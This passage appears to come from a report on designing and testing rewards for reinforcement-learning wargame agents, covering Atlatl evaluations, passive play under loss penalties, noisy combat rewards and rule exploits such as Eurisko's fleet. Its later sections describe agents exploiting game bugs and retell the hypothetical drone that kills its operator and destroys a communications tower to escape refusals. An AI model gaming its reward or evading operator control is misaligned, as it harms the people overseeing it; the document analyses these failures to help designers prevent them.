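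If luck in training shifted the seven Managers' scores by only a tenth as much, with a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error of the difference between two Managers would be about 41 points instead of 9. Only gaps of more than about 80 points would then be convincing. Occupy-City would still be clearly better than Kill, but the order of most Managers with neighbouring scores would be unknown.

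The five Boron Managers averaged 490 points on familiar positions, while the Boron Manager in the later test averaged 0.4 on new ones. The later Manager also had a coarser view of the board and could choose among only nine areas instead of 49, so familiarity can't explain the whole difference. But Black reports that he couldn't train a Manager to beat the script when every game began from a new position. A tester who reuses the training positions may greatly overestimate how well an agent will do from new ones.

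### The city and killer agents change places

Black trained and tested single-unit agents on the Boron, Scotty, Killer and City rewards twice, in the fourth and sixth chapters of his dissertation. Both tests used 5×5 boards, but games lasted ten phases in one and up to 25 in the other. Pass and Agg are versions of the Pass-Agg script that always stay in the passive and aggressive postures, respectively.

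| Agent | Ten-phase test | 25-phase test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Boron | 21.8 | 144.5 |
| Trained on Scotty | −11.5 | 60.3 |
| Trained on Killer | −18.2 | −232.7 |
| Trained on City | −103.3 | 28.0 |
| Pass-Agg script | 69.0 | 113.3 |
| Pass script | 75.0 | 122.1 |
| Agg script | 43.0 | 81.0 |

The agent trained on City was the worst of all in the ten-phase test, 85 points behind the one trained on Killer. In the 25-phase test it was 261 points ahead. The standard errors are below 1 point in the first test and below 5 in the second, so luck in the test games can't explain the reversal. The rewards had the same names and descriptions both times, but much else had changed:

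| | Ten-phase test | 25-phase test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's view | Whole board, fixed | Centred on the unit about to move |
| Training steps | 2 million | 10 million |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Units | 2 to 4 a side | 1 to 9 blue, 0 to 9 red |
| Cities | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| City placement | In the weaker side's half, or midway if equal | Anywhere |

In the longer games, a side could earn up to 600 points from cities instead of 240, which should have helped an agent that held them. A reckless agent also had more units to lose because the forces were larger. The 25-phase test included two more scripts, one that goes to the nearest city and stays there and one that chases the nearest enemy. They averaged 123.6 and −119.4 points, a gap almost as wide as the one between the trained agents. Scripts don't learn, so these games must have strongly favoured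 going for cities over chasing enemies.

However, neither of those scripts took part in the ten-phase test. Pass, which heads only for cities, and Agg, which heads for cities and enemies together, played in both tests, so they give a rough check on how much the change of games mattered. Pass led Agg by 32 points in the shorter games and 41 in the longer ones, a change small enough to be due to chance. The different games may therefore not account for the whole reversal.

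Training is the other likely cause. With the Boron reward, the centred view raised scores by more than 700 points on 5×5 boards. The City agent in the ten-phase test had the fixed view and a fifth of the training, and it may never have learned to hold a city. If so, its score of −103.3 is weak evidence about whether holding cities was a good aim. Better training could also have lowered the Killer agent's score, since an agent that gets better at attacking regardless of losses may lose more units.

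A tester could separate these explanations by playing both versions of each agent in both kinds of game. The improvement would have come mainly from training if the newer City agent also did well in ten-phase games, and mainly from the change in games if the older one did well in 25-phase games. The two versions take differently shaped inputs, but a program can produce either input from the same board.

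### When a low-scoring specialist is useful

An agent with a poor average may still be the best choice in a few positions. Suppose a generalist scores 80 points from every starting position, while a specialist scores 200 in 5 per cent of them and −120 in the rest. The specialist averages −104. A program that always picked the better agent for the position would average 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 80 = 86 points, six more than the generalist alone.

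Black built such a selector for the ten-phase games. For each agent, he trained a separate network to predict the final score from the current position, assuming that this agent played the rest of the game against Pass-Agg. Whenever a blue unit had to act, the selector let the agent with the highest predicted score choose the action. He tried four collections of agents, each adding to the one before. The best single agent, Burt-Plus, averaged 80.3. It is a script that attacks the weakest enemy in reach and takes friendly positions into account when it moves.

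| Agents in the collection | Selector's average score |
|---|---|
| Pass-Agg, Pass and Agg | 82.8 |
| The same, plus Burt-Plus | 93.8 |
| The same, plus the agents trained on Boron and Scotty | 125.5 |
| The same, plus the agents trained on Killer and City | 130.5 |

Adding the Boron and Scotty agents raised the average by 32 points, although each agent alone had scored lower than all four scripts. They must have been useful in some positions that the scripts handled badly. This is the best evidence in the dissertation that an agent's average score can understate its value.

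The evidence for the two specialists is much weaker. Adding Killer and City raised the average by only 5 points, and Black found no reliable difference between the collections of six and eight in a significance test. That result is hard to reconcile with his standard errors, because the 5-point gap is about four standard errors wide. But when he reports the test, he gives the larger collection's average as 129.6, which would reduce the gap to roughly the threshold for significance.

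The selector chose the Killer agent for 2.9 per cent of decisions and the City agent for 1.9 per cent. Black notes that these specialists may excel in the positions where they were chosen, or the predictions may have been wrong. The predictions were off by an average of 65 to 80 points. The highest of eight uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so the selector will sometimes choose even a useless agent. A tester could settle the question by saving the positions in which the selector chose a specialist, then playing each one many times with the specialist and many times with the selector's next choice.

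A staff may also keep a specialist agent because it wants an opponent with a particular style. It may accept a low score if the agent reliably fights for the town, but it would first need to know that the agent does so.

### City-first scripts and city-trained agents

Black's final experiment combined all three levels on 20×20 boards. Each game lasted 80 phases, with 9 to 27 units per side and one or two cities. Every level could use a script, a trained agent or a selector with its own collection of scripts and trained agents. The next table gives the average scores over 10,000 games, with standard errors between 8 and 13 points.

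| Commander | Manager | Units | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass-Agg script | 94.5 |
| City script | Prioritized-City script | City script | −8.8 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Pass-Agg script | −151.7 |
| Balanced script | Selector | Pass-Agg script | −277.8 |
| City script | Prioritized-City script | Selector | −908.0 |
| Balanced script | Selector | Selector | −915.6 |
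| Balanced script | Balanced script | Selector | −920.8 |
| Selector | Selector | Selector | −948.6 |
| Trained on City | Trained on Occupy-City | Trained on City | −1,669.9 |
| Balanced script | Prioritized-City script | Trained on Boron | −1,699.3 |

The hierarchy of city-first scripts averaged −8.8 points, while the hierarchy trained on city rewards averaged −1,669.9. Both had the same broad aim, so the aim can't explain the gap of more than 1,600 points. Anyone who saw only the second result might conclude that rewarding cities leads to terrible play.

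Most of the drop in score seems to come from the lowest level. Replacing scripted units with the selector lowered the score by 769 points under the Balanced scripts and 899 under the city-first scripts. Replacing the Balanced Manager with a selector lowered it by 126 points when the units were scripted and made no clear difference when they weren't. The units trained on Boron did as badly as the fully trained hierarchy, even though scripts gave them their orders. On their own 5×5 boards, they had been the best of the eleven unit-level agents.

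Black suggests that the training games may not have prepared the agents for the larger board, that the levels may have worked against each other, and that he should have retuned the settings after combining them. Some trained units may also never have reached the areas their Managers assigned. None of the rewards for single units encourages travelling to an assigned area, and he doesn't make clear whether a script controlled the units on the way. Because a Manager waits for all its surviving units, one that never arrived could leave the whole group under an outdated order.

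The results for Commanders alone are also difficult to interpret. The Commanders trained on City, Kill and Boron averaged −391.1, −444.0 and −554.5. All three beat the scripted Commanders, the reverse of the result for Managers. But the Balanced Commander script averaged −792.3 in this test and −151.7 in the final experiment, with what appear to be the same kinds of Managers and units below it. Black doesn't explain the difference, so the Commander scores are weak evidence about any of the rewards.

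The school had run into similar difficulties in 2022, when *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* found that another hierarchy of trained agents did not perform well enough for large wargames.

### Measuring behaviour directly

Black and Darken measure performance by game score, which is suitable for that purpose, but very different games can produce nearly the same score. In the 80-phase games, a side could score −1,680 because the enemy owned the cities for the last 70 phases and nobody fought. It could also score −1,700 because it lost 17 units and destroyed none, with neither side taking a city. The average of −1,669.9 could come from either pattern or a mixture.

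Of the scripted Managers, Hold stays put, Killer chases the nearest enemy and Seize-Red-City heads for the nearest red-held city, yet their average scores were within 4 points of each other. The Manager trained on Defensive scored almost exactly the same as all three, so we can't tell from its score whether it protected its units, stayed put or chased the enemy.

Black watched replays and reports that his Commanders made sensible choices, but he doesn't say how many games he watched or what he counted as sensible. A program can record what every unit does in every test game, so a tester could check for the intended behaviour directly.

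| Measure | What to record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cities held by phase | Each city's owner after every phase, and whether its new owner took it from the enemy | Whether Occupy-City captures cities early and Seize-Red-City retakes them |
| Strength lost | Damage taken and units removed in each phase | Whether Defensive preserves its force throughout the game |
| Kills | Damage dealt, units destroyed and the local force ratio at each attack | Whether Kamikaze accepts worse odds than Kill |
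| Distance to the enemy | Each unit's distance to the nearest enemy before and after it moves | Whether an agent seeks contact or avoids it |
| Last-turn moves | Attacks, captures and moves next to an enemy on each side's last turn, compared with earlier turns | Whether an end-of-game bonus changes play |

No single measure identifies an agent's style. A Defensive agent and a Kamikaze agent might both lose few units against a much weaker enemy, and an agent may lose none only because it never finds the enemy. Strength lost is more informative alongside kills and distance from the enemy. An agent that stays far away and loses nothing is avoiding battle, while one that stays close, deals damage and loses little is fighting efficiently.

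A tester would also use the last-turn record to check the claim that a 25-point terminal bonus keeps units out of the enemy's attack range at the end of the game. They would train several agents with the bonus and several without, then compare how often their units finish next to an enemy. The comparison should include only units that could have moved away, which excludes any that began their last move surrounded.

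A tester should record a Manager's orders separately from combat, because the Manager's scripted units attacked adjacent enemies under every reward. The share of orders that send units towards a city, towards an enemy or away from both is a better measure of what the Manager learned than combat is. The tester should also count how often the units reach the chosen area.

Another easy check is to score every trained agent under every reward. With seven Managers and seven rewards, this produces a table of 49 averages. Each Manager should score higher than the other six under the reward it was trained on. If the Kamikaze Manager earned more Defensive reward than the Defensive Manager, training would have failed to produce the best available policy for that reward. If the Defensive Manager came first but still abandoned its units, the reward itself would more likely be at fault.

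### Choosing the test games

Behaviour depends heavily on the starting position, so all the agents should play from the same set of positions. Atlatl makes this easy because it can reproduce a series of random positions from a single number, called a seed. The tester can then compare two agents position by position, which is usually more precise than comparing their separate averages. The tester should also break down the results by the number of cities and the initial force ratio, since holding cities can only be tested in games that have a city, and avoiding losses only in games that have enemies.

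Small scenarios with a known best plan are also useful tests. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) trained agents in eight simple scenarios and compared their scores with those of optimal play. In one scenario, two units faced one enemy on a board with an urban cell worth 0, 20 or 60 points. They illustrate how the agents' moves changed with the cell's value. In another, they moved the urban cell to five different places. They report optimal or near-optimal performance in every scenario.

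The same method could test a behaviour profile. A tester might place a unit midway between an empty city and a weak enemy, then swap the city and the enemy. An agent trained on City should go to the city both times, and one trained on Killer should go to the enemy. An agent that always moves left has learned something about the training boards rather than the intended behaviour. The tester could then strengthen the enemy step by step and note when each agent stops attacking. Kamikaze should keep attacking at odds that Boron refuses, at least while enough of the game remains for the lost unit to matter.

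The opponent also needs to vary. Pass-Agg never retreats, so an agent that waits beside a city may destroy many units simply because they come to it. Atlatl has other scripts for comparison. One stays still and attacks only adjacent enemies, while others head for the nearest city or the nearest blue unit. The script that chases blue units is a harder test of whether a Defensive agent preserves its force, because the agent should lose few units to the stationary script just by keeping its distance.

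For each reward, the tester should repeat the training several times and treat each trained agent as one result. Ten thousand games by one agent can't replace a second training run, because every game uses the same policy. Five runs would at least show whether a behaviour appears regularly or only once. If four Defensive agents kept out of reach and the fifth charged, their average distance to the enemy would not describe any of them well.

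Even an agent that passes these tests may be unsuitable for a particular exercise. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* examines how an intelligent opponent can cause a wargame to fail, and proposes that AI applications go through the US Defense Department's process of verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that software works as its designers specified, and validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. An agent that preserves its units by hiding in a corner could pass verification against the Defensive reward but fail validation as a model of a defending force.

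## Unintended strategies and how to correct them

An agent that hides in a corner may be earning the most reward it can, or it may never have learned to do better. One easy way to find out is to write a script that plays as intended, run it through the same games and add up the training reward it would have earned. The training is at fault if the script earns more than the agent, but the reward function is probably at fault if a competent script earns less.

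### When neither side will fight

Penalties meant to make an agent careful can stop it fighting at all. In *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project, Wang and Soatto set out to test whether such penalties would give wargame agents distinct styles. The project almost certainly dates from 2026, although its footer gives 2025, because Stanford's *CS224R Final Projects* lists it alongside Yang's *Reinforcement Learning for Figgie*, dated 7 June 2026.

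The game is a simplified version of Hedgemony, which the RAND Corporation designed to help defence planners divide limited resources among forces, readiness and modernisation. An attacker and a defender choose their actions at the same time for 20 turns, and each receives only 23 numbers describing its own position, its resources and some public information. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, because two players that start with random moves can reinforce each other's bad habits. Then one side at a time trained against saved earlier versions of the other.

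Wang and Soatto compared three rewards. The first followed the game's own scoring, the second added a heavier penalty for bad outcomes, and the third added a penalty for unnecessary or expensive actions. With the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attacker's Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. The defender improved about half as fast with the same amount of training, so Wang and Soatto trained it twice as much. They suggest this is because a defender has to prepare for many possible attacks, while an attacker can perfect a few.

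With the added penalties, both sides often learned to protect their scores and let time run out. Wang and Soatto had planned to compare playing styles only for reward functions under which later generations reliably beat earlier ones. The runs with penalties were too unstable to meet that condition, so the project can't show whether a loss-averse agent would fight differently from one that conserves its units. Wang and Soatto don't state the size of either penalty or how often they repeated each run, and smaller penalties might have worked.

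Their explanation is that Hedgemony's scoring already rewards caution, so the penalties counted it twice. A simple calculation shows how this can stop both sides fighting. Suppose the winner of a fight gains 10 points, the loser loses 10, and waiting earns nothing. If the reward multiplies losses by w, a side whose chance of winning is p should fight only if

10p − 10w(1 − p) > 0, or p > w / (1 + w)

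| Weight on losses (w) | Chance of winning a side needs | Blue's chances at which neither side should fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% | 50% only |
| 1.5 | More than 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 2 | More than 67% | 33% to 67% |
| 3 | More than 75% | 25% to 75% |

Under the plain score, a fight that is bad for one side is good for the other, so one side nearly always has a reason to start it. When losses count double, both sides can expect to lose points from any fairly even fight. A penalty for acting has a similar effect. With losses at their normal weight, a 2-point penalty for starting a fight means a side needs a 60 per cent chance of winning to break even.

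The clearest sign of this failure is a rising share of games that run out of time, with few attacks by either side. It may not show in average scores, because two passive agents can both finish with respectable totals. The simplest fix is to remove the penalty, train on the game score until play improves steadily, and then restore it gradually.

The designer can also discourage waiting, as Atlatl does by awarding points for cities in every phase. If the designer penalises running out of time instead, the penalty should apply only to the attacker, because a defender that holds out to the end has succeeded.

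Caution doesn't always lead to inaction. In the German battalion-level simulation, Möbius and colleagues could tell their agent either to attack as quickly as possible or to keep its own losses low. They describe keeping losses low as usually the better strategy, though they give no figures. The attacker in their game has to take an area from the defender, which may have kept the cautious agent moving.

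An agent can also avoid a useful action because it has hardly ever tried it. Yang trained an agent to play Figgie, a four-player card-trading game, and it learned to sell cards but almost never to buy them. Buying from opponents who asked too little was profitable, but the untrained agent did it so rarely that it had little chance to learn this. Having the agent first imitate a scripted player helped only slightly.

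Yang then counted each purchase 15 times during imitation, added a small bonus for profitable purchases and gave the agent information about good buying opportunities. Against three random opponents, purchases rose from 0.7 to 4.5 a game and average profit from $118 to $164. The original reward already favoured buying, so a designer who rewrote it would have been correcting the wrong thing.

### When luck decides the reward

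Many wargames settle combat partly by chance, so a sound attack can fail and a foolish one can succeed. An agent rewarded for the actual result then learns the wrong lesson, at least for a while. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) studied this problem at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*. Two simulated fighters learned to fight a third, each carrying four missiles. A missile's chance of destroying its target fell steadily with the distance it flew, from 75 per cent at 20 kilometres to 25 per cent at 60.

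Luck evens out only over many games. A tester needs about 200 games with each tactic to distinguish one that wins 60 per cent of the time from one that wins 50 per cent, with a gap of two standard errors. Toubman and colleagues gave their agents 100 to 300 encounters for all of their learning.

Their solution was to reward the quality of the shot. During training, missiles did no harm, and the encounter continued after each one reached its target. The reward for the nth missile to arrive was

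rₙ = Pₙ × (1 − r₁ − r₂ − … − rₙ₋₁)

where Pₙ is its kill probability. In an example from Toubman's later doctoral thesis, the first missile has a kill probability of 0.1 and the second 0.8. The first earns 0.1. The second earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves 0.18 for any that follow.

Each missile's reward is the chance that it decides the fight. For the second missile, this is the chance that the first misses and the second hits, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A side's total reward is therefore its chance of scoring the first kill, given the missiles both sides fired. Enemy missiles also use up part of the total, so a good shot that arrives late earns less. The formula removes the luck of individual shots, but for any fixed policy the average reward is the same as if the agent received 1 for each win and 0 for each loss.

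Toubman and colleagues compared this reward with a plain win/loss reward and with one that also included time and missiles used. Once learning had levelled off, agents trained on kill probability did 10.9 to 15.0 per cent better than those trained on wins and losses, depending on the enemy's tactics. They did 10.0 to 19.4 per cent better than those trained on the third reward. It is unclear from the study whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

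*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis, reports a second test with a different kill-probability curve. The table gives the share of encounters the learning side won at the end of training.

| Enemy tactics | Win/loss reward | Win/loss, time and missiles | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Close range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evasive | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
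| Mixed | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

The average gain over the win/loss reward was 8 percentage points, or 12.6 per cent in relative terms. The agents didn't learn any faster, and the advantage appeared only after 40 to 80 encounters. It was largest against the evasive enemy.

Besides reducing noise, the new reward was stricter with mediocre tactics, which may explain part of the gain. These agents chose if-then rules from a list, and the reward after each encounter changed how likely they were to choose the same rules again. A rule's weight changed by 100 × (reward − 0.5) but could not fall by more than 25, so a win added 50 and a loss subtracted only 25. Under the win/loss reward, a tactic that won 40 per cent of the time gained weight on average, because 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = 5. Under the kill-probability reward, a tactic that earned 0.4 every time lost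 10. The limit on falls in weight favours risky tactics, much as the cut-off at zero does in Black's Boron reward.

The same limit helps explain why the reward for time and missiles brought no improvement. It gave a losing side up to 0.25 for surviving longer and firing more missiles, but every reward from 0 to 0.25 reduces a rule's weight by 25, so the agents could not learn to tell a good defeat from a bad one. A designer therefore has to check how the learning algorithm uses a reward as well as how the reward is calculated.

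A tester can check whether luck is distorting a reward by replaying the same orders from the same position with different random numbers. If the reward varies widely, the designer can base it on the average result instead. In a game where an attack has a one-in-three chance of destroying a unit worth 100 points, the agent would receive about 33 points for attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. This works only if the simulation can calculate the odds. Otherwise, the designer can average the results of many repeated games, which takes far more computing time.

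### When the rules allow an absurd plan

If a game's rules have a gap, a reward for winning can produce play that no commander would accept. The best-known case in wargaming is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. In 1981 it entered a national tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players designed fleets of spaceships and used them in battle. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* recounts that the program won easily, using design principles it had discovered "with some help from its inventor".

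Unlike Black's agents, which learned from a reward, Eurisko searched through possible fleets using rules of thumb about which designs were worth trying. It could revise those rules as it went. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by collins355, lists 96 ships, 75 of them armoured missile ships of a single design. They were slow, but numerous enough to outlast smaller fleets of more sophisticated ships.

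The fleet also had its ships trade places during battle. The rules allowed this, but other players had tried it only in desperation, near the end of a battle. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that the exchange took longer, but their changes created new loopholes. Eurisko won again with a new fleet design. Because damaged ships could reduce the whole fleet's agility, the design included a ship that sank itself when hit.

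*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* reports that Lenat credited 60 per cent of the winning design to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, and argues that even this probably overstates the program's share. The tournaments show that a person and a search program together can find weaknesses that experienced players have missed, but they do not show what a reward-trained agent would find alone.

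Other programs have found such weaknesses without that kind of help. Toubman describes a 2018 experiment in which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained agents on the scores of Atari games. In one game, the agent found two bugs, one previously unknown, that let it score without limit.

Adding a penalty to the reward is often a poor way to fix a gap in the rules. Penalising a fleet for every ship it loses would discourage it from sinking its own, but also from ordinary fighting, and might make it passive. If the manoeuvre would be impossible in a real battle, the designer should change the rule or remove the action from the agent's choices. The designer then has to restart training and search for exploits again, because a new rule can open a new gap, as it did in 1982.

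Whether a rule is realistic is sometimes a matter of judgement. In Atlatl, a city keeps earning points after its captor leaves, which may be reasonable if the population won't resist but absurd if it will. To see how much a strategy depends on such a rule, a tester can change the rule, let the trained agent play again and measure how far its score falls.

### The drone that attacked its operator

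In 2023, a US Air Force officer told a conference a story, which he later said was a thought experiment, about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The story spread widely as an account of a real test before the officer corrected himself and said the Air Force had not run such a simulation.

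The story does illustrate a real weakness in some reward functions. Suppose each missile site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three strikes out of ten. A drone that follows orders earns 70 points, and one that no longer receives them earns 100. A penalty of more than 30 points for killing the operator would remove the incentive to do so, but the drone would still gain 30 points by destroying the tower. The designer would have to think of every way the drone could block the operator's orders and penalise each one.

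A safer reward function awards points only for strikes the operator has approved. The obedient drone still earns 70 points, while a drone that cuts itself off earns nothing. The designer would then need to check that the drone didn't get approval by misreporting its targets. The simulation can also block any unapproved strike, so the agent doesn't have to learn obedience.

Nobody trained the drone, so the story provides no evidence of whether, or how often, a learning algorithm would find this plan. An agent could discover it only if the simulation included the operator and the tower as possible targets, and the agent attacked them during training and received more reward afterwards. Atlatl has no such targets, so an agent trained there could not learn to attack its commander.

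### Matching the repair to the cause

Reckless attacks may come from the reward or, as perhaps in Generals.io, from too little training. Charges on the last turn happen more specifically because late losses carry little penalty under a reward like Boron. Varying the length of games, without telling the agent when the game will end, makes these charges harder to plan.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the reward | Test | Repair |
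|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides avoid fighting until time runs out | Penalties make even fights unprofitable for both | Count attacks and unfinished games, then retrain without the penalties | Return to the game score and add caution in small steps |
| The agent abandons sound attacks or repeats lucky ones | The reward depends on a single chance result | Replay the same orders with different random numbers | Pay for the average result |
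| The agent wins with an impossible manoeuvre | The reward counts any win the rules allow | Change the rule and see how far the score falls | Correct the rule or remove the action, then retrain |
| The agent evades human control | Forbidden actions still earn points | Compare the reward available with and without the operator | Pay only for approved actions, or block the others |
| The agent attacks recklessly | Losses are missing or too cheap, or the reward cuts off falls in the score | Raise the enemy's strength step by step, and train a copy for longer | Deduct losses in full, unless longer training solves the problem |
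| Units charge on the last turn | Late losses cost almost nothing | Compare last-turn attacks with earlier ones at the same odds | Deduct losses at the same value in every phase, or vary the final turn |
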